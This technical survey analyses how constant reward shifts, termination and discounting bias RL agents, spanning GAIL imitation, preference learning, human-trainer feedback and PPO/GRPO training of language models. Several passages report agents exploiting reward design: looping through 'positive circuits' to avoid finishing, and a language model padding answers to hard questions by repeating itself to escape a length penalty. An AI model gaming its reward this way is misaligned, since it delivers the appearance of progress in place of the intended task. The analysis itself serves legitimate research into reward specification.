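This reward always lies between 0 and 1, so the agent still gains by surviving, but it gets almost nothing for poor imitation. At x = −2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with random behavior, the reward is 0.002, compared with 0.13 for −log(1 − D). It improved the score on Space Invaders by 12.5% over GAIL's positive reward and also did better on two other simple games, Asterix and Breakout. The negative and two-signed rewards did poorly on these games, which Chirra and colleagues attribute to early termination. Since GAIL's reward is also never negative, the sign alone can't explain the new formula's advantage. Because losing ends the episode in all three games, neither the search nor these tests could reveal a harmful survival bias.

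### A deliberate negative shift

Termination bias can help when only success can end an episode. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, improve a large pretrained robot policy on such tasks. They first clone the demonstrations, then reward each action according to how much more likely the cloned policy is to take it than a random policy is. The reward is positive for expert-like actions, negative for wrong actions in familiar states and about zero in unfamiliar states.

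With positive rewards, the robot can collect more reward by avoiding success, because success ends the episode. Scherer and colleagues therefore subtract the reward's maximum from every reward, so that no step earns more than zero. The most expert-like actions then earn close to zero, while an unfamiliar state incurs a penalty equal to the full shift. The complete method reached a success rate of at least 90% on five of six simulated tasks.

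The justification given for the original reward is potential-based shaping, which preserves the optimal policy, but that guarantee doesn't cover a shift without a terminal correction. In the robot's task, the shift mainly encourages the robot to succeed sooner, but in the room with lava, it could encourage the agent to step into the lava.

### Diagnostic tasks for early and late termination

An agent's score on an ordinary task reflects both its skill at imitation and any bias toward short or long episodes. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces two tasks that isolate the bias, because the agent only has to learn whether to continue or end the episode. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or end the episode early by leaving from the second state. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so staying to the end totals 10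 in the first task and −10 in the second, while leaving at the first opportunity totals 2 or −2.

Freire and colleagues trained three published implementations of GAIL on demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. A comparison between GAIL and another method could therefore come out either way, depending on which implementation the researchers used and whether their task favored long episodes.

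### Information in the ending itself

Correcting the bias makes such comparisons fairer, but the maintainers of imitation, a code library for this field, argue that the designer's choice of when an episode ends still reveals part of the goal. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the episode ends when the pole falls, so any constant positive reward teaches the right behavior. In MountainCar, the episode ends when the car reaches the top of a hill, so any constant negative reward works. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward, which shows little about whether it could learn a more complicated goal.

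A learned reward for the absorbing state doesn't remove this information. If expert walkers never fall and beginners often do, the discriminator can recognize a beginner from the input that marks the absorbing state. The agent then learns to stay upright even if the discriminator has learned nothing about how the expert walks. According to the maintainers, the correction only lets every algorithm exploit the leak equally.

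The maintainers of the imitation library recommend comparing algorithms only on episodes of fixed length, which is also common in preference learning. With a fixed length, a robot that falls stays on the ground until time runs out, and the discriminator has to learn from its posture and movements that the expert doesn't behave this way. By default, the library stops with an error if a user trains GAIL, AIRL or a preference-based method on episodes of varying length. Users can override the check, and the maintainers accept this when the termination condition is trivial compared with the task. For example, a robot hand that has to solve a Rubik's cube learns little about the solution from episodes that end when the robot falls over.

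Fixed-length episodes waste training time that early termination would save. Chirra and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps for their simulated robots but kept variable lengths for the three games, because fixing them made performance significantly worse. The drop could come from the wasted time or from the missing information about when a game is lost, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

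## Rewards learned from comparisons and from human trainers

Imitation learning needs an expert who can perform the task, but people can judge an agent's behavior even when nobody can demonstrate the task well. They can choose the better of two recordings, or praise and scold the agent as it acts. Comparisons may contain no information about the reward's zero point, and rewards from praise and scolding tend to be too high.

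### What segment length reveals

When people compare two *segments*, or short clips of behavior, designers usually assume that they tend to prefer the one with the higher total reward. Adding c to every reward in segments of m and n steps changes the difference between the totals by

cm − cn = c(m − n).

A constant added to the reward cancels out of a comparison only if the two segments are equally long. If their lengths differ, the constant changes the predicted preference, so the comparison data can determine its value.

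Suppose every step in a grid earns the same unknown reward r, and people compare a two-step segment with a five-step one, neither of which reaches the exit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that they prefer the shorter segment is

1/(1 + e^−(2r − 5r)) = 1/(1 + e^(3r)),

which is 0.95 if r = −1 and 0.05 if r = +1. A designer who finds that people choose the shorter segment 95% of the time can therefore infer that each step costs 1 and that the agent should leave the grid.

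The inference fails if people don't judge segments by adding up rewards. Suppose the true reward is -1 per step, but both segments follow the best route and the longer one gets closer to the exit. People who care about progress might choose the longer segment 95% of the time. The same formula then gives r = +1, and an agent trained on that reward would never leave. People who think the agent moved equally well in both segments would choose each segment half the time, which gives r = 0 and makes all routes equally good.

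*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that people rarely judge segments by summed reward alone. In one of its examples, each step gives a reward of −1 and both segments last two steps, so both total −2. One segment follows the best route, while the other sets the agent back by four steps. The usual model predicts no preference between them, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

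Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, the expected return the agent loses by not acting optimally. The first segment has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4. Their 2022 paper on models of human preference found that regret predicts real human choices better than summed reward does.

Two complete episodes that start in the same state and run to termination differ by the same amount in regret as in total reward, at least when actions have predictable results. For example, a three-step route to the exit totals −3 and has no regret, while a ten-step route totals −10 and has a regret of 7, so the difference is 7 by either measure. Comparing complete episodes can therefore identify the constant under both models.

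### A learned advantage used as a reward

The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. The best action has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. A segment's regret is the negative sum of its advantages. So if people judge segments by regret but a designer assumes people judge by total reward, the fitted function approximates the advantage instead of the reward.

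An exact advantage function would be safe to use as a reward. Knox and colleagues prove that it has the same optimal policies as the original reward, because the best action in every state earns 0 and no action earns more. Potential-based shaping produces this same reward when each state's potential is its optimal value.

When segments have equal length, however, the advantage fits the data equally well with any constant added, so the maximum of the learned function is arbitrary. In a grid where each step has a reward of −1, a step toward the exit has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, because the agent wastes that step and needs another to return. The table shows what happens if the learned function is too high by c and an agent treats it as a reward, without discounting.

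| c | Step toward the exit | Step away | One step back and forth | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Leave |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Leave |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Never leave |

An agent can avoid the problem by acting *greedily* on the learned function, taking the action with the highest value in the current state without adding up future values. In the table, the greedy choice is always the step toward the exit, because c raises both options equally.

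For agents that do add up future values, Knox and colleagues suggest letting segments continue past termination. A three-step segment that exits on its first step then contains one real step and two steps in the absorbing state, which are each worth zero. Two three-step segments can therefore contain different numbers of real steps, so the constant no longer cancels when they are compared. If people judge by regret, a segment that exits by the best route and then stays in the absorbing state ties with one that takes three good steps toward the exit. This tie pushes the learned value of a good step toward zero.

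They tested this on 30 randomly generated grids, using a program that gave preferences based on regret. Including the absorbing steps moved the highest learned value in each state closer to zero, and more data moved it closer still, without reaching zero. According to the paper's main text, agents that used the learned function as a reward improved greatly, while greedy agents hardly changed. A figure caption attributes the improvement to the greedy agents, but it probably swaps the two methods, since an appendix agrees with the main text and a constant can't affect greedy choices.

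In a further 1,080 runs on 90 smaller grids, the two ways of using the learned function performed differently in only 75. Knox and colleagues used the most rewarding *loop*, a series of steps that returns to its starting state, to predict which would do better. If some loop has a positive total, an agent that treats the function as a reward never terminates, and if all loops have negative totals, it always does. It therefore has an advantage over the greedy agent when this bias suits the task. The prediction was right in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal.

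A designer could also shift the learned values separately in each state so that the highest is zero. This made the two methods perform identically in the 90 small grids, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because people might in fact be judging by summed reward. If the learned function were the true reward of −1 for every step, the shift would turn every reward into 0, and the agent would have no reason to end the episode.

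### Fixed lengths, normalization and sign constraints

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues that popularized this kind of learning, avoided the problem by making all episodes the same length. The paper's reason, as quoted by the maintainers of the imitation library, is that human feedback then becomes the agent's only guidance about what to do. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed-length episodes are common partly because learned rewards perform poorly when episodes vary in length.

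Christiano and colleagues also normalized the learned rewards to an average of zero. This removes large offsets, which can slow learning, and it can't change the best policy in episodes of fixed length. When episodes vary in length, normalization sets the constant, but not necessarily to a suitable value, because the average depends on whose behavior the designer averages over.

In the last row of the table, a step toward the exit earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. If three quarters of the steps in the sample lead toward the exit, the average reward is 1. Normalization subtracts this average, leaving rewards of 0.5 and −1.5, so each round trip loses 1 and the agent should leave. If only a quarter of the steps lead toward the exit, the average is already 0, so normalization changes nothing and the agent should move back and forth forever.

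A designer who knows what termination means can choose the sign of the rewards instead. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) represents the learned reward as a tree of simple rules that people can read. The rules sort each step into one of about 20 groups, and all steps in a group earn the same reward. To set these rewards, the method estimates each trajectory's return from the comparisons, spreads it evenly over the trajectory's steps, and averages the results within each group.

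Before spreading the returns, Bewley and colleagues shift them so that either the highest or the lowest is zero, which makes all rewards negative or all positive. They tested the method on three simulated flying tasks. In Land, an aircraft approaches a runway, and ending an episode generally means success, so they used negative rewards to discourage delay. The other two tasks always last 20 steps, so the sign is arbitrary, and they chose positive rewards because they considered them easier to interpret.

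They state that the sign has no effect on how well the model reproduces the preferences. This is true of the estimated returns, because the shift adds the same amount to each trajectory's return. It may not be true of the finished tree if trajectories differ in length. Suppose a quick landing takes 10 steps, a slow one takes 20, and the quick one's estimated return is 10 higher. In the extreme case of a tree with a single group, every step gets the same reward, which is the sum of the two returns divided by 30.

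| Constraint | Estimated returns (quick, slow) | Reward per step | Returns predicted by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest is zero | 0 and −10 | −0.33 | −3.3 and −6.7 |
| Lowest is zero | 10 and 0 | 0.33 | 3.3 and 6.7 |

The first tree predicts that people prefer the quick landing, and the second predicts that they prefer the slow one, although both start from the same comparisons. A larger tree could separate the steps of the two landings and avoid the reversal.

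The comparisons may not provide the information needed to choose the sign constraint. If a crash also ended the episode, negative rewards could give an early crash a higher return than a long, careful approach.

### Trainers who mostly give praise

People can also give an agent rewards directly while it acts. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015), Knox and Stone study agents that learn only from this feedback. The trainer presses one key to give a reward of +1 and another to give a punishment of −1. The agent fits a model that predicts the trainer's feedback for each action.

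Human trainers tend to give more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a car up a hill, and found this pattern in all but one, who gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more reward than punishment even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

A trainer who rewards good steps and ignores bad ones can have the same effect as a positive reward shift. Suppose one trainer gives +1 for a step toward the goal and 0 for a step away, while another gives 0 for a step toward it and −1 for a step away. The first trainer's reward is always higher by 1. Both teach a short-sighted agent, one with a discount factor of 0, to head for the goal. But moving back and forth earns +1 per lap from the first trainer and −1 from the second, so a far-sighted agent can gain from doing this under the first trainer.

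Knox and Stone call a loop with positive total reward a *positive circuit*. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, circling forever for an average reward of 0.5 per step gives a discounted return of about 50, so the trainer would have to make finishing worth more than that for the agent to prefer it.

They first took 19 models of trainers' feedback from the earlier hill-driving experiment and trained new agents on them with various discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. Every model's agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the poor performance came from the objective rather than from a failure to learn. But the trainers had taught agents with a discount factor of 0 and might have behaved differently with far-sighted ones.

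In a second experiment, trainers could adapt their feedback. People recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each person trained an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and training stopped after five successes or 300 steps. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 feedback models, 35 contained a positive circuit that would trap an agent with a discount factor of 1.

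Trainers adapted to some extent. Everyone who taught an agent with γ = 0 gave mostly reward, while most who taught agents with γ of 0.99 or 1 gave mostly punishment. One trainer remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. Yet half of all the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit, meaning a loop with a positive total reward.

Knox and Stone considered making all feedback negative but rejected the idea because, like Bewley and colleagues' constraint, it assumes that every ending is a success. Instead, they made the task continuing, so the robot returned to the start after reaching the water and kept receiving rewards. Adding a constant to every reward then can't change the best policy. In a new experiment with 107 trainers, success was generally high at every discount factor below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success.

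The change removes the objective effect but leaves a learning effect. The agents in that experiment updated their value estimates for the whole grid about 40 times per step, which would be impractical in a large task. Knox and Stone therefore tried a planner that concentrates on states near the agent. With γ = 0.99 in the continuing task, agents using this planner took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for agents that updated the whole grid. The likely reason is that unexplored states kept their initial value of zero, so mostly positive feedback made familiar states look better.

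Another experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal. When both the pit and the goal ended the episode, the limited planner reached the goal ten times more often than the full planner (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that the limited planner was less likely to discover the positive circuits.

### Praise as communication

Trainers may create positive circuits because they don't intend their feedback to be accumulated. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compares using rewards as incentives for a learner that wants as many as possible with using them to communicate whether an action was right or wrong. Positive circuits interfere with rewards used as incentives, but not with rewards used to communicate.

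In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, 39 people trained simulated dogs to enter a house by a path without stepping into the garden. In each of 24 trials, the person watched a different dog take one step and responded on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats). Ho and colleagues added up the responses along a six-step loop that followed the path and returned through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants.

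Most participants evidently believed that dogs value future rewards, since 92% said that a dog would accept two scoldings followed by four praises rather than receive nothing. Yet they still gave feedback that such a dog could exploit.

In the second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog appeared to improve, and on the last day it walked the loop. Feedback for the loop still totaled +0.67 on average, but the total was positive for only 24 of the 37 people. Participants also gave smaller rewards for correct steps as training went on, which suggests that some were weaning the dog off treats. A simple theory that treats feedback as comments on individual actions doesn't explain this decline.

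The dog's movements followed a script, so participants couldn't find out whether different feedback would have stopped the circling. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, adds experiments in which people taught programs that learned from their feedback. Some programs were built to maximize the feedback, and others to treat it as evidence about what the teacher wanted. Across all the experiments, people were strongly biased toward using feedback as communication.

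On this account, the agent's designer should change how the agent interprets praise. The communicative learner in the 2015 paper chooses the action with the best feedback in the current state. So does an agent with a discount factor of 0, and so does one that acts greedily on a learned advantage. Adding a constant to all feedback therefore doesn't change which action any of them chooses.

Some feedback would still mislead a learner that looks only at the current step. In the first dog experiment, 17 participants tended to praise a dog for being on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. The learner can't tell from this praise which way to go.

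Agents that learn only which step is right also adapt poorly when their surroundings change. Knox and Stone blocked the best route for agents that had learned to reach the water in the continuing task. Nine of 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found another route within 100 steps, while none with γ below 0.9 did.

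## Response length when a language model gets one score per answer

A human trainer can praise or scold an agent after every step, but developers of language models often score only the complete answer. This removes most of the effect that a reward shift has on length. A language model writes one token at a time, so each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. An answer ends when the model writes an *end-of-sequence token*. The model can do this at any point, so it controls the length of its episodes.

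*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (Ye, Pham et al., 2025) describes a common setup in which the model receives the score as a reward on the end-of-sequence token. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee et al., 2025) notes that developers commonly set the discount factor to 1. The return then equals the score, so adding a constant c to the score of every answer adds c to every return and doesn't change how the answers rank. If the model received a score at every step, adding c to each score would change the return by an amount that depends on the answer's length.

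The shift is harmless only if the program adds it to every answer, including unfinished ones, and doesn't discount the score.

### Scores for unfinished answers

A model may never write the end-of-sequence token, so training programs stop each answer at a token limit. The program then has to score an unfinished answer. If it gives every unfinished answer the same fixed score, adding a constant to the scores of finished answers can change whether finishing scores higher than running to the limit.

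| | Average finished answer | Unfinished answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | −2 | 0 | Run on |
| Add 3 to finished answers only | 1 | 0 | Finish |
| Add 3 to every answer | 1 | 3 | Run on |

Giving unfinished answers a fixed negative score doesn't necessarily discourage them. If that score is −1 and finished answers average −2, an unfinished answer still scores better than average. When the scores come from a reward model fitted to comparisons, their zero point is arbitrary, so a designer has to look at the scores of finished answers to know whether the penalty is large enough. Subtracting a penalty from the unfinished answer's own score avoids this problem, because adding a constant to the reward then changes all the scores equally. Leaving unfinished answers out of training also makes the constant harmless, but it doesn't directly train the model to finish.

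In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Yeo, Tong and colleagues trained two models that had already learned to write long solutions to math problems. A correct answer scored 1. Answers grew until many hit the limit of about 14,000 tokens, and accuracy fell. An unfinished answer presumably scored 0, the same as a wrong one. The models would have gained nothing by running on, so the growth must have had another cause. The share of unfinished answers eventually leveled off below 100%. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the limit itself had started to act as a penalty.

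They then tried a rule that gives unfinished answers −10. As an answer gets longer, its score falls from 2 to 1 if it is correct and rises from −10 to 0 if it is wrong. This made both length and accuracy more stable. But a long wrong answer is penalized less than a short one, and with enough training the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself.

Yeo and colleagues also varied the scores for correct answers without changing the other scores. In one version the score fell from 6 to 5, and in another from 10 to 9. The table gives the probability of being correct at which an answer's expected score is zero, which is roughly the score of a wrong answer just below the length limit.

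| Score of a correct answer | Very short answer | Answer of half the maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| 6 falling to 5 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 10 falling to 9 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

A model that is not confident enough in its answer does better if it keeps writing. Yeo and colleagues found that answers were longer when correct answers scored lower relative to wrong ones, which they call trained risk aversion. Adding 4 to only the scores of correct answers therefore shortens answers. Adding 4 to every score, including the score for unfinished answers, would leave the best policy unchanged.

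### Discounting a single score

With a discount factor below 1, a score shrinks toward zero the later it arrives. At γ = 0.999, a score of 1 is worth 0.91 at the end of a 100-token answer and 0.37 at the end of a 1,000-token answer, while a score of −1 is worth −0.91 and −0.37. Discounting therefore favors shorter answers when the score is positive and longer answers when it is negative. Adding 2 to a score of −1 makes it 1, which changes the preference from longer answers to shorter ones.

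Fatemi and colleagues consider discounting a safer way to encourage short answers than a penalty on each token, which could make the model stop before it has solved the problem. They say that discounting doesn't introduce misleading local optima. But they score a correct answer 1, a wrong one −0.5 and one without a result in the required box −1. Discounting brings the negative scores closer to zero as the answer gets longer, so a model that expected to fail would gain by giving a longer answer.

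Discounting also weakens the signal for the early part of a long answer. At γ = 0.99, a score 500 tokens away counts for less than 1% of its value. Yeo and colleagues tested three discount factors for the correctness score and kept a separate repetition penalty the same. Accuracy on 500 math problems was 57.8% at γ = 1, 55.2% at 0.999 and 47.9% at 0.99, compared with 50.4% before reinforcement learning. With a lower discount factor, the model also switched approaches more often, abandoning those that didn't quickly lead to an answer.

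For these reasons, Fatemi and colleagues advise against discounting, but they recommend a related setting in the training algorithm that can have a similar effect.

### The cost of drifting from a reference model

Many training programs charge the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the version from which training started. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities to every next token and positive otherwise. Ye and colleagues show that the expected total reward is

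(expected score) − β × (sum of the KL divergences at each token),

where β sets the price of drifting. A longer answer adds more terms to the sum, and none of them is negative. If β is 0.01 and the divergence averages 0.02 per token, 500 tokens cost 0.1 and 5,000 tokens cost 1. Ye and colleagues conclude that the penalty could prevent a model from learning to write long solutions.

The model can avoid the KL penalty without ending its answer, unlike a constant step penalty. The KL penalty is zero on any token where the model gives the same probabilities as the reference model. If every answer had the same score, the best policy would therefore be the reference model, with its usual distribution of lengths, whereas a constant penalty on each token would make the shortest answer best.

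The KL penalty can lengthen answers that training has made shorter than the reference model's. Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical language model, without first teaching it to write long solutions. Its answers became shorter, then longer again, but never exceeded their original length. The KL divergence fell while the length recovered, so the researchers suspect that the penalty was pulling the model back toward its original behavior.

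Ye and colleagues added a small reward for longer answers to offset the KL penalty. Without this reward, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers didn't get longer during training on math problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers got longer on math problems but not on programming tasks. The effect of training on length depends on the starting model and the task, so it is hard to attribute a change in length to the scores alone.

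### Policy gradients, baselines and PPO

Whether shifting every score affects what training finds depends on how the algorithm turns scores into changes in the model. A *policy gradient* method samples answers and adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. For each token in an answer with score S, it moves the parameters in the direction

(S − b) × ∇ log π(token),

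where π(token) is the token's probability given the text so far, and ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction that increases a quantity fastest. The number b is a *baseline*. It may depend on the prompt and the text so far, but not on the token the model picks next.

Subtracting a baseline from the score doesn't change the average update, because the effect of a number shared by all choices averages to zero. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of stopping at a given point in its answer, controlled by a single parameter, the log-odds of stopping. Raising this parameter increases the log-probability of stopping at a rate of 0.8 and decreases the log-probability of continuing at a rate of 0.2. If every answer scores 10 and there is no baseline, samples that stop push the parameter up by 8 and samples that continue push it down by 2. The average push is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.

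Any single sample still moves the parameter by 8 or −2, so a large shared score adds noise to training. Subtracting a baseline of 10 removes all this noise. Adding a constant to every score therefore affects learning unless a suitable baseline is subtracted. If the baseline b is the expected score given the text so far, S − b estimates the chosen token's advantage, measured here against the model's average choice instead of the best one.

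*Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO) learns its baseline with a *critic*, a network that predicts the final score from the text so far. PPO reuses each batch of answers for several updates and limits how far they can change the model. If A is the advantage of a token and ρ is its new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a good token's probability has risen to 1 + ε times its old value, or a bad token's has fallen to 1 − ε times its old value, moving it further in the same direction does not increase the objective.

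PPO calculates the advantage from the critic's errors. If V(s) is the critic's prediction in state s and r is the reward on a token, the error at token t is

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

with the value after the last token set to zero. The estimated advantage without discounting is

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …,

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is often 0.95. At λ = 1, the sum equals the final score minus the critic's prediction at token t. Lower values reduce noise but rely more on the critic.

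### Does a negative score lengthen answers under PPO?

Fatemi and colleagues argue that PPO with λ below 1 favors longer answers when the score is negative and shorter answers when it is positive. If they are right, adding a constant to every score could change whether answers get longer or shorter during training.

They consider an answer of T tokens with a single score r at the end, and call the critic's last error R = r − V(s_{T−1}). This error counts fully in the advantage of the last token, λ times in that of the token before, λ² times in the one before that, and so on. Its weights sum to about 1/(1 − λ) in a long answer. The *loss*, which PPO minimizes, is the negative of the quantity above, averaged over the tokens. It is therefore roughly proportional to

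−R/(T(1 − λ)),

plus a term for the critic's earlier errors. If R = −0.5 and λ = 0.95, this comes to 0.1 for 100 tokens and 0.01 for 1,000 tokens, so the longer answer has the lower loss. If R = 0.5, the values are −0.1 and −0.01, and the shorter answer has the lower loss.

To test this, Fatemi and colleagues trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on four olympiad problems that it failed to solve even with many attempts. Every answer scored −0.5. The loss fell as the answers became longer, which they regard as direct evidence that minimizing the loss makes answers longer.

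The formula predicts the same correlation regardless of why answers get longer, because it divides by T. PPO also can't lower its loss by choosing T directly. It changes the probabilities of tokens in answers it has already sampled, so a lower loss on longer samples doesn't by itself train the model to write longer answers. In the stopping example, the average update is zero when every token gets an advantage of −0.5.

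The formula is reliable only if the critic's predictions hardly change from token to token. If each earlier error can be as large as e, together they can change the loss by up to about e/(1 − λ). For this to stay below the main term, e must be less than |R|/T, which is 0.0005 for a 1,000-token answer with R = −0.5.

A sounder argument for the same conclusion starts from the advantages of individual tokens. If the critic is untrained and predicts 0 everywhere, all errors before the last token are zero, and a token's advantage is the final score multiplied by λ once for every token that follows. λ therefore acts exactly like a discount factor, so delaying a negative score makes it less bad.

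In the stopping example, an answer that stops immediately has an advantage of −0.5. If an answer that continues has 50 more tokens after this point, its advantage here is only −0.5 × 0.95⁵⁰, or about −0.04. The pushes no longer cancel:

0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.5) − 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.04) ≈ −0.07.

Stopping becomes less likely. With a score of +0.5, the same calculation gives about +0.07, so stopping becomes more likely. With λ = 1, stopping and continuing have the same advantage, so the score doesn't make stopping more or less likely.

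This effect fades as the critic learns. If every answer scores −0.5, a critic that predicts −0.5 at every token makes no errors, so every advantage is zero. Fatemi and colleagues assume that the critic's predictions never quite reach the true score. They argue that a penalty for moving away from previous predictions keeps them between their initial value of zero and the true score.

But a penalty for moving away from the previous predictions only slows the critic down, because those predictions change with each update. If each update sets the prediction halfway between its previous value and −0.5, it goes from 0 to −0.25, −0.375 and −0.44, and approaches −0.5. The prediction would stay permanently short of −0.5 only if the penalty were for moving away from the original predictions.

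In the experiment with the four unsolved problems, every policy that gives finished, boxed answers is equally good. Adding 0.5 to all scores would raise the scores of these answers to 0, which a critic that starts at 0 already predicts. Adding 1 would raise them to 0.5 and initially favor shorter answers. These effects arise during learning and depend on the gap between the scores and the critic's starting predictions. Repeating the experiment with shifted scores would test this explanation.

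### Evidence from problems the model can solve

Fatemi and colleagues also trained models on problems they could sometimes solve. They used three sets of four competition problems, with average success rates of 16%, 25% and 37.5% before training. On all three sets, answers became shorter as accuracy rose. They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight problems and tested it on four standard benchmarks.

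| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |

Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, but the whole increase came from the last benchmark, which covers science and engineering. Accuracy fell slightly on the three math benchmarks.

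The large drop in length fits the theory, since scores rise as a model solves more problems. A simpler explanation is that the model's correct answers were already shorter. Before this training, its correct answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong answers averaged 11,519, so making correct answers more likely would shorten the average whatever constant the designer added to the reward.

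The sign of the score does not easily explain the first experiment by Yeo and colleagues. They used PPO with λ = 1 and scores that were never negative, yet answers grew until they reached the length limit. Fatemi and colleagues expect little pressure toward longer answers in that case, and possibly a bias toward short ones. In the experiment where answers shrank and then recovered, Yeo and colleagues used λ = 0.95 and the same three scores as Fatemi and colleagues. Something other than the sign must have mattered in at least some of these runs.

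### GRPO and comparisons within a group

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) does without a critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives every token in an answer the advantage

A = (score of the answer − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Adding the same constant to every score in a group shifts the mean by that constant and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the constant cancels exactly.

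| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 11, 10, 10, 10 | 10.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

Unlike PPO's critic, the group mean adjusts immediately to a shift in the scores. Every answer that scores below the mean has a negative advantage, even if none of the original scores are negative. Fatemi and colleagues show that if k of N answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, then correct answers have an advantage of √((N − k)/k) and wrong ones have an advantage of −√(k/(N − k)).

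The exact cancellation also simplifies length penalties. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about recordings and score its reasoning against a list of criteria. Longer reasoning tends to satisfy more criteria, so they add a term proportional to 1 − (number of tokens)/L, where L is a reference length. The 1 is the same for every answer, so it cancels under GRPO and leaves a step penalty, a fixed amount subtracted for each token.

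If all answers in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that group. *NGRPO* (2025) addresses this by including an imaginary answer with the top score when it calculates the mean. With four wrong answers at 0 and an imaginary one at 1, the mean is 0.2, so all four wrong answers fall below it. But if a designer added 10 to the real scores and not to the imaginary one, the wrong answers would end up above the mean.

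Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train the small DeepSeek model on four olympiad problems it did not solve, so only the KL penalty remained in the loss. They report that the model quickly converged to answers of fewer than 80 tokens, although a caption describes this as a collapse of the minimum length. They suspect that short answers incur a smaller penalty. But training started from the reference model, which incurs no penalty at any length, so something else must first have moved the model away from it.

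### Dividing by the length of the answer

GRPO's usual loss averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group, so each token in an answer of T tokens has a weight of A/T, where A is the answer's advantage. If A is −0.58, each token has a weight of −0.0058 in a 100-token answer and −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that dividing by answer length favors long answers when the advantage is negative and short ones when it is positive. Their variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, omits this division and the division by the standard deviation. Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer has more tokens to add up as well as a larger divisor, so the relationship is less simple than Liu and colleagues imply.

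The stopping example supports Liu and colleagues. Suppose answers that stop have 100 tokens, answers that continue have 150, and all have an advantage of −1. Without division by answer length, the average pushes on the stopping parameter are −0.16 and +0.16, which cancel. With it, they are −0.16/100 and +0.16/150, which leave a net push of about −0.0005 against stopping. If the advantage is +1 instead, the net push favors stopping. The standard policy gradient sums over an answer's tokens without dividing by their number, so the division changes the direction of the update as well as its size.

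Fatemi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about direction with a different argument. If an answer has a negative advantage, lowering the probability of its end-of-sequence token reduces the loss and makes the model more likely to continue. But lowering the probability of any other token in the answer also reduces the loss, and makes stopping at that point slightly more likely. Without the division, these opposing effects can cancel, as the example shows, so a negative advantage doesn't guarantee longer answers.

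By one calculation, no longer dividing the loss by answer length would make it roughly 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. A designer can keep the loss small without favoring any length by dividing every answer's loss by the same number, such as the token limit.

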